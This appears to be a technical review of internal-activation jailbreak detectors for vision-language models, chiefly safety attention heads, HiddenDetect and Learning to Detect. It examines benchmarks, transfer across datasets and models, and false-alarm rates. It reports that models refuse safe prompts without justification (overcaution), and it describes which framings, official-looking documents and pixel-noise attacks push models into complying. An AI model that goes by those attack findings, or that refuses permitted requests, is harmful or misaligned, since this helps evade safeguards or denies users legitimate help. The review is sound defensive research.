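IBM also scored only prompts from VLGuard's "Unsafe" category, which Zong and colleagues define as prompts with harmful pictures. If IBM used the same definition, the test had 442 prompts and the selected heads reduced the number of misses from 62 to 17. The test would also fill a gap, because the VLGuard figures for SAHs seem to cover only harmless pictures with harmful or harmless instructions. IBM may have used a different definition, because *Granite Vision* describes another VLGuard category, "Safe-Unsafe", as unsafe pictures with safe instructions, the reverse of the original definition.

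Leaving out the benign prompts is a more serious problem, because a detector that flagged 96.2% of prompts at random would match the selected heads. The improvement could come from better discrimination between harmful and benign prompts, or the labelled examples could have made the system more likely to answer "harmful" to any prompt.

Zhao and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-13B whether answering each prompt would generate harmful content. It caught about 93% of the harmful prompts in MM-SafetyBench, but its accuracy over harmful and safe prompts was only 58.7% because it also called most of the safe ones harmful. A linear probe on the model's first-token logits, with the same question in the prompt, reached 87.2% accuracy. The internal signal was more accurate than the model's answer in that case, but IBM would need false-alarm figures to show the same for its selected heads.

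### The vision-encoder and token-position controls

To test their choice of heads and position, Zheng and colleagues trained classifiers on activations from other parts of LLaVA and from other moments.

| Source of the activations | MM-SafetyBench (%) | VLGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder, top 1 | 92.61 | 50.00 |
| Vision encoder, top 16 | 94.04 | 50.00 |
| Vision encoder, top 32 | 93.28 | 50.00 |
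| Language model, average over prompt tokens | 67.11 | 90.35 |
| Language model, last step of the reply | 89.55 | 92.12 |
| Language model, last prompt token | 95.38 | 98.42 |

On MM-SafetyBench, the vision encoder almost matches the safety heads even though it doesn't receive the question, and the text-only classifier of Zhao and colleagues did nearly as well without the picture. Results on this dataset therefore can't show that the safety heads combine the question and the picture.

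The encoder's success has two possible explanations. Each combined picture shows the key phrase in large letters, and CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, so its activations may reflect what the words mean, which would be real information about harm. But the harmful and benign pictures also come from two different teams, and any difference in how the teams generated them would help a classifier too.

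The evidence from Zhao and colleagues is inconclusive. Their classifier on CLIP's image embeddings was only 76.8% accurate, and adding the picture to the question lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 87.1%. Their training data also included 1,000 ordinary prompts from LLaVA's training set, labelled safe, which may have led the classifier to treat any picture with a printed phrase as harmful. A cleaner test would use the same pipeline and settings for both halves of the dataset, and check whether accuracy drops when the printed phrases are removed.

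The pictures in VLGuard seem to carry no information about the label, so the safety heads' 98.42% must come from the instruction. A text classifier given only the instruction might do equally well, but Zheng and colleagues did not include one as a control.

Averaging the tokens gave only 67% accuracy on MM-SafetyBench, which is hard to explain by image tokens diluting the question. The CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 divides a picture of 336 by 336 pixels into patches of 14 by 14, which gives 576 image tokens. In a prompt with 60 text tokens, the image tokens would make up about 90% of the average and could dilute the question. This is consistent with the fall in accuracy from 98% to 90% on VLGuard. On MM-SafetyBench, however, the pictures alone are enough for 93% accuracy, so an average that consists mostly of image tokens should still do well.

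One possible reason is that the search chose heads for their output at the last token, and those heads may extract little of use at the image positions. If Zheng and colleagues had repeated the search on averaged activations, they might have found other heads and a higher accuracy. The comparison supports reading these heads at the last prompt token, but it doesn't prove that the earlier positions lack a signal.

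### When harmful prompts are rare

Half of the prompts in these tests are harmful. In ordinary use the share is far lower, and this changes what a refusal means. Let $\pi$ be the share of prompts that are harmful. At the rates for LLaVA on MM-SafetyBench, the defence refuses 96.43% of harmful prompts and 9.97% of benign ones, so the probability that a refused prompt is harmful is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{refused}) = \frac{0.9643\,\pi}{0.9643\,\pi + 0.0997\,(1-\pi)}$$

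The table applies this to one million prompts.

| Harmful prompts | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | Share of refusals that are of harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 482,150 | 49,850 | 90.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 96,430 | 89,730 | 51.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,643 | 98,703 | 8.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 964 | 99,600 | 1.0% |

If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, only about 1 refusal in 100 is of a harmful prompt.

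SAHs causes only some of these refusals. The unmodified LLaVA already refuses 5.06% of the benign prompts, or about 50,500 in the last row. Adding SAHs blocks another 836 harmful prompts but also about 49,100 more benign ones, or roughly 59 benign prompts for each harmful one. For Qwen-VL-Chat, whose pass rate fell by only 0.65 points, the ratio is much better, at about seven to one.

Some of these refusals may be helpful answers that contain a listed phrase, such as "It is important to consider". The benign prompts in MM-SafetyBench also imitate the format of the harmful ones, so the detector would probably raise fewer false alarms on everyday questions. The example shows how strongly the result depends on the false-alarm rate, but it isn't a forecast for a real service.

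If 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the defence can refuse only about 0.1% of benign prompts for half of its refusals to be of harmful ones. A stricter threshold might achieve that but would let more attacks through. Zheng and colleagues report results at a single setting, without AUROC or a curve of attack success against pass rate, so how many more is unknown. Measuring this would also take a larger test set, because a 0.1% rate means only one or two refusals among 1,680 benign prompts.

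### Safe prompts that look harmful

A detector can score well on its own dataset and still flag safe requests that resemble harmful ones. Zong and colleagues found a similar problem when they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLGuard. They tested the model on XSTest, a set of text questions that includes 250 safe ones with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The original model answered 91.2% of the safe questions. It answered 41.6% after fine-tuning on VLGuard alone, and 80.8% after fine-tuning on VLGuard with 5,000 ordinary examples.

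VSCBench, the benchmark by Geng and colleagues, extends this kind of test to images. One half has 1,800 prompts in which the same question comes with a safe or an unsafe picture. For example, a question about extracting the active ingredients from a plant appears with roses and with poppies. The other half turns the 450 questions of XSTest into image-text prompts in four formats. GPT-4o judges a reply to a safe prompt correct if it contains no unjustified refusal or warning, and a reply to an unsafe prompt correct if it refuses or points out the risk. The table shows the percentage of correct replies for five of the eleven models, all from 2024 or earlier.

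| Model | Same question, safe picture | Same question, unsafe picture | XSTest, safe | XSTest, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.2 | 65.9 | 87.0 | 79.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.7 | 89.1 | 56.2 | 95.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 91.6 | 30.5 | 88.3 | 55.5 |
| VLGuard-tuned model, 7B | 54.0 | 62.4 | 34.9 | 93.2 |
| SPA-VL, tuned on safety preferences | 44.7 | 77.5 | 19.7 | 94.8 |

The VLGuard-tuned model gave an unjustified refusal or warning on 46% of the safe pictures and 65% of the safe XSTest prompts. When the XSTest questions came as plain text, it handled 72.7% of the safe ones correctly, so turning a question into a picture made it more likely to refuse or warn. Among the safe pictures, it handled 92.4% of those about illegal activities correctly but only 22.0% of those about health and drugs. These rates count unneeded warnings as errors, so they are not directly comparable with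 the pass rates for SAHs.

Zong and colleagues found no loss of helpfulness on VLGuard's own safe prompts, where the tuned model did about as well against GPT-4V's answers as the original. The tuned model was overcautious only on harder prompts. The SAHs detector for VLGuard was trained on the same training set, and its 98.92% pass rate was measured on the same kind of safe prompt, so it could also be overcautious on harder prompts.

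Geng and colleagues tested a related remedy, which shifts a model's activations at one layer while it generates. For the VLGuard-tuned model, it raised the share of correct replies to safe discrimination prompts from less than a quarter to 55.4%. It also lowered accuracy on general questions about science and images.

VSCBench didn't test any detector that reads attention heads. The half of the benchmark with matched pictures would be a good test for one, because the question's wording can't reveal whether the prompt is safe. A detector that relied on the instruction alone would flag both versions of a prompt or neither, and would score 50%.

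## Transfer to new datasets, attacks and models

Zheng and colleagues claim that the SAHs detector generalises, citing three kinds of test. A detector built on one dataset lost about 10 points of accuracy on another. A detector built for one pixel-noise attack missed more attacks when tested on a second, but still stopped most of them. They also built detectors for three models, but they searched for new heads each time, so they did not test whether a detector built for one model works on another.

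### From MM-SafetyBench to VLGuard

In the first test, Zheng and colleagues selected heads and trained the classifier on MM-SafetyBench, then applied both to VLGuard without further training. This detector was 88.6% accurate, compared with 98.42% for one trained on VLGuard itself. If they used only the 1,116 test prompts with safe pictures, as seems likely from their other VLGuard figures, the transferred detector made about 127 errors and the one trained on VLGuard made about 18.

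In that case, the detector can't have learned only to judge pictures. Judging pictures alone would give about 94% accuracy on MM-SafetyBench but only 50% on this part of VLGuard, so the detector must be using the instructions to reach 88.6%.

The detector may still rely on vocabulary, which can predict most of the labels in MM-SafetyBench. Openly harmful requests probably share many words across datasets. To measure this effect, researchers could train a classifier on only the text of the MM-SafetyBench questions and test it on VLGuard's instructions. Zheng and colleagues don't report such a control.

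Testing on a second dataset protects against shortcuts that exist only in the first. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* gave a linear classifier only coarse colour statistics from VLGuard's pictures, and the classifier separated safe pictures from unsafe ones with an AUROC of 0.989. A detector trained on VLGuard could use those colours to flag unsafe pictures without recognising anything in them. A detector trained on MM-SafetyBench can't learn VLGuard's colours, although a general tendency to flag dark pictures might help it by coincidence. VLGuard's 442 unsafe pictures would therefore make a useful zero-shot test, but the 88.6% figure probably doesn't include them.

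Zheng and colleagues also applied their detectors to VLSafe without retraining. VLSafe has no benign prompts, so this test can't measure false alarms. The harm is also explicit in the text, as in a question about using skis to hurt other people, which makes these prompts easy to flag for a detector that responds to words.

### Two ways to fail on a new dataset

A detector can lose accuracy on a new dataset because its threshold no longer fits or because its scores no longer rank harmful prompts above benign ones. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* calls the first problem threshold shift and the second ranking collapse. Suppose a detector flags every prompt that scores above 0.5, and in a new dataset two benign prompts score 0.6 and 0.7 and two harmful ones score 0.8 and 0.9. The detector flags all four, but with a threshold of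 0.75 it would make no mistakes. If the benign prompts instead score 0.6 and 0.9 and the harmful ones 0.7 and 0.8, the AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold separates the two groups. Zheng and colleagues report only accuracy for the transfer to VLGuard, so it is unclear how much of the loss a new threshold would recover.

The study found both problems in two newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B and the small SmolVLM2-2.2B. It transferred linear probes between VSCBench and MSSBench, another benchmark in which the safety of a request depends on the scene in the picture. Each probe's threshold was meant to flag 5% of the benign prompts in its original dataset. Probes moved from MSSBench to VSCBench flagged 55.0% to 79.5% of the benign prompts, while those moved the other way flagged 1.7% to 13.6%.

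Resetting the threshold with benign prompts from the new dataset brought false alarms back to about 5%, but the probes then caught only 6.4% to 14.4% of the harmful prompts. Even choosing thresholds using the correct answers raised the detection rate to no more than 14.8%. The AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.67, so some probes ranked prompts no better than chance.

For comparison, probes trained on the target dataset caught between 34.4% and 88.9% of harmful prompts. The upper end is inflated because more than half of the MSSBench records shared a photograph with the training data. When no test photograph appeared in training, the range was 29.9% to 41.3%, which was still much better than the transferred probes did.

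The SAHs detector might do better on these benchmarks than the study's probes, which averaged hidden states over the image tokens. Those tokens contain nothing about the question, whereas the SAHs detector reads heads that can use the whole prompt. But VSCBench and MSSBench are harder than VLGuard's openly harmful instructions, because the wording often doesn't reveal which prompts are unsafe. The study didn't test safety heads, and its table of earlier methods lists their evaluation as having no such controls.

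### What happens when the detector uses more heads

Zheng and colleagues also varied the number of heads in the detector. Accuracy on MM-SafetyBench, the source of the training data, kept rising as they added heads, but zero-shot accuracy on VLGuard peaked at about 16 to 40 heads and then fell. They attribute the drop to noise from the additional heads, arguing that only a small group of heads holds information about safety.

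The extra heads probably carry information that is useful only on MM-SafetyBench. Noise alone is a poor explanation, because it should not improve accuracy there. Suppose one head gives the right answer for 90% of the prompts in both datasets. Two others are right 85% of the time on MM-SafetyBench, because they respond to its typical phrases, but only 50% of the time on VLGuard. If the heads make independent errors, a majority vote of all three raises accuracy from 90% to 95% on MM-SafetyBench but lowers it to 70% on VLGuard.

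This is a form of overfitting that a normal held-out test can't detect, because held-out prompts from MM-SafetyBench contain the same typical phrases as the training prompts. A developer who chose the number of heads by accuracy on MM-SafetyBench would choose too many.

Zheng and colleagues don't explain how they chose the number of heads for the headline 88.6% result. If they chose it by looking at accuracy on VLGuard, the test data influenced the detector, and the figure is somewhat optimistic. They could avoid this by using a third dataset to choose the number.

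Detectors built on random heads did much worse on VLGuard than detectors built on safety heads. The few-example search therefore finds heads whose signal transfers better than an average head's. It is less clear that this advantage comes from training on so few examples. Zheng and colleagues could test this by comparing safety heads with heads chosen by probes trained on 10% of the data, and with random heads from the same layers.

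Unlike adding heads, training the detector on more prompts from MM-SafetyBench raised its accuracy on both MM-SafetyBench and VLGuard in Zheng and colleagues' tests. This is good evidence for the method, because the extra data should have done little for accuracy on VLGuard if the detector had mostly learned peculiarities of MM-SafetyBench.

### From one pixel-noise attack to another

The two adversarial sets, ADV-64 and ImgJP, use noise in the picture to make a model comply. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

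| Attack | Unprotected model | With SAHs |
|---|---|---|
| ADV-64 | 66.17 | 1.29 |
| ImgJP | 65.11 | 7.26 |

Only the ImgJP result measures transfer. Zheng and colleagues call it zero-shot, which implies that they trained the detector on ADV-64 and that the 1.29% comes from a test on the same kind of attack. With the detector in place, attacks succeeded nearly six times as often on ImgJP as on ADV-64, but the detector still cut successful attacks on ImgJP by about 89%.

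The noise in ADV-64 makes the model more likely to produce derogatory sentences. ImgJP is built from a list of harmful instructions in eight topics, and the noise for each topic is meant to make the model follow that topic's instructions when added to any picture in the group. A detector that works on both sets has therefore handled some change in the attack. But Zheng and colleagues created both sets to target LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the same limit on how much each pixel may change, so the two kinds of noise may leave similar traces in the model's activations.

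The paper doesn't report a pass rate for benign prompts for either result. The benign examples are the 100 and 60 original photographs, but the paper doesn't specify which requests accompanied them. If they were harmless questions, the detector could succeed by recognising harmful words and ignoring the noise. If they were the same harmful requests that accompanied the altered photographs, the detector could succeed only by detecting the noise, and it would have learned to pass openly harmful requests whenever the picture is clean.

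Researchers could settle the question by combining original and altered photographs with harmless and harmful requests, so that neither the noise nor the words always go with the same label. They would also report false alarms for harmless questions about noisy pictures, such as photographs taken in poor light.

Zheng and colleagues don't report how the detector trained on MM-SafetyBench performs on pixel noise. That test would be more demanding, because the training data presents harm only through words and generated pictures. Yin and colleagues found that part of the signal of harm survived jailbreaks in text-only models, which gives some reason for optimism, although their detector's results varied by model. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) uses a stricter protocol, training a layer-based detector on two families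 of attack and testing it on a third. *SALLIE* (2026) also covers prompt injections, in which text or a picture carries instructions that the user didn't intend. Nobody seems to have tested safety heads on these.

Attackers who know about the detector and design their prompts to evade it remain a largely separate, unsettled test.

### Attacks that the detector has not faced

Knowing which features of a prompt make models comply helps in choosing further tests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *MMJailBench*, a benchmark that varies these features separately. It combines each of 272 harmful requests with six framings, five kinds of picture and two ways of delivering the instruction, giving 16,320 prompts. They ran all the prompts on 16 models from 2025 and 2026. GPT-5 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a score of 4 or more counted as a successful attack.

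| Feature | Versions in the benchmark | Closest test of the SAHs detector |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Academic analysis, system role, fiction, code, filling in a set structure, supposed safety purpose | None |
| Picture | Dangerous scene, workplace scene, professional role, identity card, authorisation document | Pictures of the harmful topic in MM-SafetyBench |
| Instruction | Typed, or written in the picture | Key phrase written in the picture in MM-SafetyBench |

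Framing had the largest effect, with a gap of more than 40 percentage points between the most and least successful versions. The effect depended on the model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B complied with 91% of the requests framed as academic analysis and less than 1% of those that gave it a system role. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 complied with 36% of the academic requests and 51% of the system-role ones. An academic or fictional framing also adds many harmless words to a prompt, which could mislead a detector that relies on vocabulary.

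The pictures had a smaller effect. In a separate comparison, attacks succeeded 34.77% of the time without a picture. Adding an authorisation document raised this by 12.96 points, an identity card by 10.47 and a dangerous scene by 8.45. Blank pictures, noise and nature photographs added at most 2.19 points, so most of the increase came from what the pictures show. The SAHs detector was trained on MM-SafetyBench, where the pictures illustrate or spell out the harmful topic. That training data has no harmful prompts with official-looking documents that make the request seem legitimate.

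The advantage of authorisation documents over dangerous scenes is less certain than the comparison suggests. Across all 16 models, the average attack success rate was about 47% with documents and 45% with dangerous scenes, and five of the eight open-weight models complied slightly more often with the dangerous scene. Documents are still worth testing because the detector has not seen them.

Attacks succeeded less often on average when the whole instruction was written into the picture (40.59%) than when it was typed (50.70%). This was partly because models sometimes misread the picture, but a gap of more than 8 percentage points remained after Wang and colleagues excluded those cases.

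Wang and colleagues also examined Gemma 3 12B at the last prompt token, the position that the SAHs detector reads. The activations for prompts with authorisation documents and those with dangerous scenes moved further apart in deeper layers, with the sharpest increase at layer 42. At that layer, the last token also attended less to the words that name the harmful task when the picture was a document. If a detector's heads behave the same way, they would receive a weaker signal from prompts with documents. The analysis doesn't establish this, because it covered whole layers and attention weights and did not intervene on either.

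Like VLSafe, MMJailBench contains only harmful requests. It could show how many new kinds of attack a detector misses, but not whether the detector can tell a misleading document from a genuine one. To test that, researchers would need matching harmless requests, such as a question about safe storage from a pharmacist with an identity card.

### Repeating the search on another model

Zheng and colleagues built SAH detectors for LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT4-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, all from 2023. For each model, they searched for heads and trained a new classifier on its activations. Attack success rates were low on all three, so the procedure works on more than one model. A developer with labelled prompts and access to a model's activations can probably build a similar detector.

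This is different from moving a detector, which would mean using one model's heads and weights on another model without a new search. That would not work between unrelated models. Training divides the work among heads differently in each model, so the fifth head of layer 14 in LLaVA has no special relation to the fifth head of layer 14 in Qwen-VL-Chat. The 128 numbers that a head outputs also have no shared meaning across models, so even if the dimensions matched, the classifier would apply its weights to the wrong values.

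Two studies used other methods to search for safety-related heads in vision-language models. *Granite Vision* selected heads in IBM's 2025 model using a few labelled examples per class, and *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* ranked heads in older models by ablation. Both located new heads in each model and reused none from other models.

Transfer looks more promising between models built on the same base model. Zhou and colleagues compared the heads that mattered most for refusal in two such text-only models, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5. The two sets overlapped strongly with both of their ablation methods. They then put the base model's attention weights, from before safety training, into the safety-trained model. It remained almost as safe, which suggests that attention heads acquire much of their role in safety during pretraining.

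Two of the three models that Zheng and colleagues tested have related language models: LLaVA-1.5-7B uses Vicuna, and their version of MiniGPT4 uses Llama 2. Zhou and colleagues studied this relationship, and the same heads might carry the signal in both models, but Zheng and colleagues don't report how far the heads overlap. The text-only result wouldn't settle this, because Zhou and colleagues chose heads by the effect of removing them, while Zheng and colleagues chose them by probe accuracy.

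### Fine-tuned versions of one model

Developers often fine-tune a model after release, for example to teach it a new task or make it safer. A detector that survived fine-tuning would spare them from collecting labelled prompts and repeating the search for each version. There are three levels of success to test:

| What the fine-tuned model reuses | What researchers must redo | What success would show |
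|---|---|---|
| The procedure | Search and classifier | The method works on the new version |
| The heads | Classifier | The same heads still carry the signal |
| The heads and the classifier | Nothing | The signal keeps the same form |

No published study appears to have tested the second or third level for safety heads. The available evidence is mixed. Zheng and colleagues found more safety heads in LLaVA after fine-tuning on VLGuard, so this training changed the output of at least some heads. But in text-only models, *When Thinking Backfires* reports that the shift it associates with refusal persisted after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Zheng and colleagues had both versions of LLaVA, so they could have run the original detector on the fine-tuned version with little extra work.

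### Models from 2025 and 2026

The SAHs detector also seems to be untested on open-weight models from 2025 and 2026, such as Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, though at least some of them contain the information it would need. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* tested this with its groups of four prompts, in which only a request to act in a dangerous scene is unsafe. Probes on the last prompt token ranked the unsafe prompt first in 95.8% of groups in Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% in SmolVLM2-2.2B.

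The signal was strongest in intermediate layers and had weakened by the end of the model, where the scores were 83.1% and 55.6%. A search over heads in all layers could choose heads in the intermediate ones. A probe given the picture and the request from separate runs, so that the model never combined them, reached 93.0% and 85.9%. Separate heads for dangerous scenes and for action requests might therefore be enough for most of the score. A search that looks for one head at a time could miss both kinds, because neither predicts the label alone.

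Newer models also differ in how much a detector could help. In MMJailBench, attacks succeeded 19.84% of the time against Qwen3-VL-8B and 72.22% against GLM-4.1V-9B. Even a perfect detector could stop at most about 20 more of every 100 such attacks against Qwen3-VL-8B. False alarms would do as much harm as on a more vulnerable model, so a detector that is worthwhile for LLaVA may not be for a model that already refuses most attacks.

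### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often a long one, before they reply. The SAHs detector would read the last prompt token, before the chain of thought begins. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), a study of four open-source models, points out that these models can decide to refuse at any point in the chain of thought. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* describes a sharp drop in text models' measured intention to refuse as the reasoning ends.

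The detector only needs a sign that the prompt is harmful, so a late refusal decision is a problem only if that sign also appears late. A reasoning model may have little need to assess a request before it starts reasoning, and may identify the danger in a picture only after several steps. Heads that work well in LLaVA's first forward pass could then have no useful counterpart at the same position in a reasoning model.

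To test the detector on a reasoning model, researchers could train probes on each head at the last prompt token and at several points in the chain of thought. If the probes are accurate at the last prompt token, the detector would save more computation than it does with LLaVA, because a flagged prompt would skip the chain of thought as well as the reply. If they are accurate only at later points, much of that saving disappears. The test is important because training multimodal models to reason often raises the success rate of jailbreaks, according to findings cited in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026).

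## Comparison with detectors that read whole layers

Some detectors read the hidden states of whole layers instead of the outputs of chosen heads. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* that one such detector reached an average AUROC of 0.9999 across five attacks. Its average fell to between 0.968 and 0.982 with a different set of benign prompts. Nobody appears to have compared a layer-based detector with safety heads on the same harmful prompts, so it is unclear whether choosing heads gives a better detector.

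### What a hidden state contains

A layer adds the outputs of its heads to the hidden state it receives. In the simplified formula of Zheng and colleagues, a linear probe with weights $w$ on the resulting hidden state computes

$$\langle w, x_{l+1} \rangle = \langle w, x_l \rangle + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \langle (O_l^h)^{\top} w,\; a_l^h \rangle$$

The layer probe therefore reads every head in the layer, with weights $(O_l^h)^{\top} w$ for head $h$. The output matrices of the layer's 32 heads together form a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. If that matrix is invertible, some $w$ produces any desired head weights, so reading the heads together loses nothing. But the probe is constrained because the same $w$ must also read $x_l$, which already contains the outputs of all earlier layers. After 20 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the hidden state is the sum of the prompt's embedding, 20 feed-forward outputs and 640 head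 outputs. The head outputs alone have 81,920 numbers, which are combined into 4,096.

A hidden state sums the outputs of many components, which can hide a signal that is clear in a single head. Suppose a head writes 2 along some direction for harmful prompts and −2 for benign ones, with random variation of standard deviation 1. A probe on that head is right about 98% of the time. If other components add unrelated variation along the same direction with a standard deviation of 4, the sum has a standard deviation of about 4.1, and a probe along that direction is right only 69% of the time. A probe on the whole hidden state can still recover the signal if the unrelated variation also appears elsewhere in that state, because it can estimate the variation there and subtract it, but it needs enough labelled examples to learn how.

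Adding head outputs together can also help detection. Suppose ten heads each write 0.5 for harmful prompts and −0.5 for benign ones, and their outputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 2. A probe on any one head is right 60% of the time, so a search that tests heads individually would reject them all, but their sum classifies 79% of prompts correctly. A hidden state also includes the output of the feed-forward blocks, which Fu and colleagues found to matter more than attention for refusal in LLaVA-OneVision. A head detector captures that contribution only if a later head copies it.

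A logistic regression on 32 attention heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B has as many weights as one on a whole layer, because each head outputs 128 numbers and 32 heads together give 4,096, the length of one hidden state. It can therefore overfit just as easily, despite being called sparse. A detector with 16 heads has half as many weights, and one with 40 heads has more than the layer probe.

What differs is where the numbers come from. The 32 heads can come from many layers, and each keeps its own weights.

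### HiddenDetect

HiddenDetect, the method of Jiang and colleagues, measures how strongly a model's hidden states point towards words of refusal. It fits no classifier.

To build a list of such words, Jiang and colleagues gave the model toxic image-text prompts and collected the words that recurred in its refusals. They then converted each layer's hidden state at the last prompt position into a score for every word in the vocabulary, as the model does after its final layer to choose its next word. They added any refusal-related word that was among a layer's five highest-scoring words, and repeated this until the list stopped growing. The final list has 20 entries, including "sorry", "illegal", "warning" and "conspiracy".

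The refusal vector $r$ has a 1 for each listed word and a 0 for every other word. The score of layer $l$ is the cosine similarity between this vector and the layer's vocabulary scores $h_l$:

$$F_l = \frac{h_l \cdot r}{\lVert h_l \rVert\, \lVert r \rVert}$$

For example, with a vocabulary of four words, "sorry", "illegal", "the" and "cat", $r = (1, 1, 0, 0)$. A harmful prompt with scores of (3, 1, 2, 0) has a similarity of 0.76, and a benign prompt with scores of (0, 1, 3, 2) has a similarity of 0.19.

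To choose the layers, Jiang and colleagues used six safe and six unsafe prompts. At each layer, they subtracted the average similarity of the safe prompts from that of the unsafe ones, then found the first and last layers where this gap was larger than in the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, the range was layers 16 to 29. The detector's score is the area under the curve of $F_l$ across these layers. For example, three layers with similarities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 would give a score of 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45.

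In Jiang and colleagues' own tests, HiddenDetect averaged an AUROC of 0.922 on LLaVA-1.6-7B, 0.903 on CogVLM and 0.826 on Qwen-VL-Chat. It did best on harmful instructions written into pictures (0.997 on LLaVA) and worst on MM-SafetyBench (0.846). The benign prompts in both tests came from MM-Vet. Using all layers instead of the selected range lowered the score on written instructions from 0.830 to 0.640.

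The 0.830 and the 0.997 seem to measure the same detector on the same kind of data. The smaller figure is an AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, and parts of the paper also call the main results AUPRC. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5 on any test, but its AUPRC equals the share of harmful prompts in the test, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without that share.

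The layer selection is also less independent of the tests than "training-free" implies. Two of the six unsafe prompts follow the MM-SafetyBench format, and another uses the same numbered list as the written-instruction test. The effect is probably small, since these prompts only set the range of layers.

A bigger weakness is that the method relies only on signs of refusal, which jailbreaks are designed to suppress. An attack that moves the hidden states away from words such as "sorry" also lowers the detector's score.

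### Learning to Detect

Liang and colleagues train their detector on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts and never show it an attack. It works in two stages.

In the first stage, they fit one logistic regression per layer to the hidden state to estimate the probability that the prompt is unsafe. They train on 100 pairs of prompts and validate on another 100. The unsafe prompts come from AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, and the safe ones from GQA, a set of questions about pictures. An image generator made a matching picture for each prompt. They keep only the layers whose regression is at least 90% accurate. This reduces a prompt to at most one probability per layer, in place of the 131,072 numbers in 32 hidden states.

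In the second stage, they train an auto-encoder, a small network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it, on the lists from 320 safe prompts. Since it has only learned the patterns of safe prompts, it should rebuild other patterns badly. The detector flags a prompt when the error is large:

$$\delta = \lVert \hat{S} - S \rVert^2$$

Here $S$ is the list of probabilities and $\hat{S}$ is the rebuilt version. All the errors Liang and colleagues report are below 1, which suggests they average over layers. Suppose three layers give a harmful prompt probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5, and the auto-encoder rebuilds them as 0.03, 0.06 and 0.04. The average squared error is 0.17, more than twice their threshold of 0.075 for LLaVA. With the same reconstruction, a safe prompt with probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03 has an error of 0.0001.

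The approach depends on attacks leaving some trace in the probes, and they did. Across layers, the probes on average gave attacked prompts a lower probability of being unsafe than plain unsafe prompts, but a clearly higher one than safe prompts. This agrees with Yin and colleagues' finding that part of the harm signal survives jailbreaks in text-only models.

The probes were more than 90% accurate by the fourth layer. Liang and colleagues attribute this to visual information, which they think makes the concept of safety emerge earlier than in text-only models. A simpler explanation is that the probes could separate the AdvBench and GQA prompts by the form of the sentence. AdvBench prompts request something harmful, while one of the GQA examples asks whether a light vehicle is tall and large.

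### Results with two sets of benign prompts

The tests used five attacks. MML encrypts the request across the picture and text and has the model decode it. JOOD transforms the input into an unusual form, and HADES combines constructed images with small perturbations. VAJM and UMK use pixel noise, and UMK also adds an adversarial text prefix. HADES comes with its own prompts, and Liang and colleagues applied the other four attacks to 400 prompts from MM-SafetyBench.

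They paired the attacks with 400 benign prompts from SEED-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, and then with 400 from MM-Vet2, a newer version of MM-Vet. The table shows the average AUROC over the five attacks. GradSafe, the third detector, uses the model's gradients instead of its activations.

| Model | Benign prompts | Learning to Detect | HiddenDetect | GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
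| LLaVA-1.6-7B | SEED-Bench | 0.9999 | 0.8665 | 0.7303 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | MM-Vet2 | 0.9798 | 0.8065 | 0.6079 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SEED-Bench | 0.9999 | 0.6759 | 0.9531 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MM-Vet2 | 0.9820 | 0.8160 | 0.9396 |
| CogVLM | SEED-Bench | 0.9999 | 0.9414 | 0.7547 |
| CogVLM | MM-Vet2 | 0.9677 | 0.8196 | 0.6369 |

Pairing each of 400 harmful prompts with each of 400 benign ones gives 160,000 pairs. An AUROC of 0.9999 means the detector ranks about 16 of them in the wrong order, and 0.98 means about 3,200. Both tests used the same attacks, so the change comes entirely from the benign prompts.

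On LLaVA, the auto-encoder's reconstruction error averaged 0.0095 for SEED-Bench prompts, with a maximum of 0.238, and 0.107 for MM-Vet2 prompts, with a maximum of 0.747. The lowest error for any HADES attack was 0.245, which is higher than the error for every SEED-Bench prompt but not for every MM-Vet2 prompt. SEED-Bench resembles the GQA questions that the auto-encoder was trained on. MM-Vet2 resembles them less, and the auto-encoder produces higher errors for unfamiliar prompts, which the method treats as a sign of an attack.

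The fall in AUROC understates the practical problem of false alarms once the detector uses a threshold. Liang and colleagues set theirs so that 90% of the roughly 200 prompts in a separate benign set pass. With this threshold, the detector for LLaVA has an F1 score of 0.988 on SEED-Bench, or about 10 false alarms among 400 benign prompts if it catches every attack. On MM-Vet2, the average error of 0.107 is above the threshold of 0.075. If the errors follow a typical skewed distribution with the reported mean and spread, 40% to 50% of these harmless prompts would trigger an alarm. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but miss some attacks. Liang and colleagues report neither F1 scores nor detection rates at low false-alarm rates for MM-Vet2.

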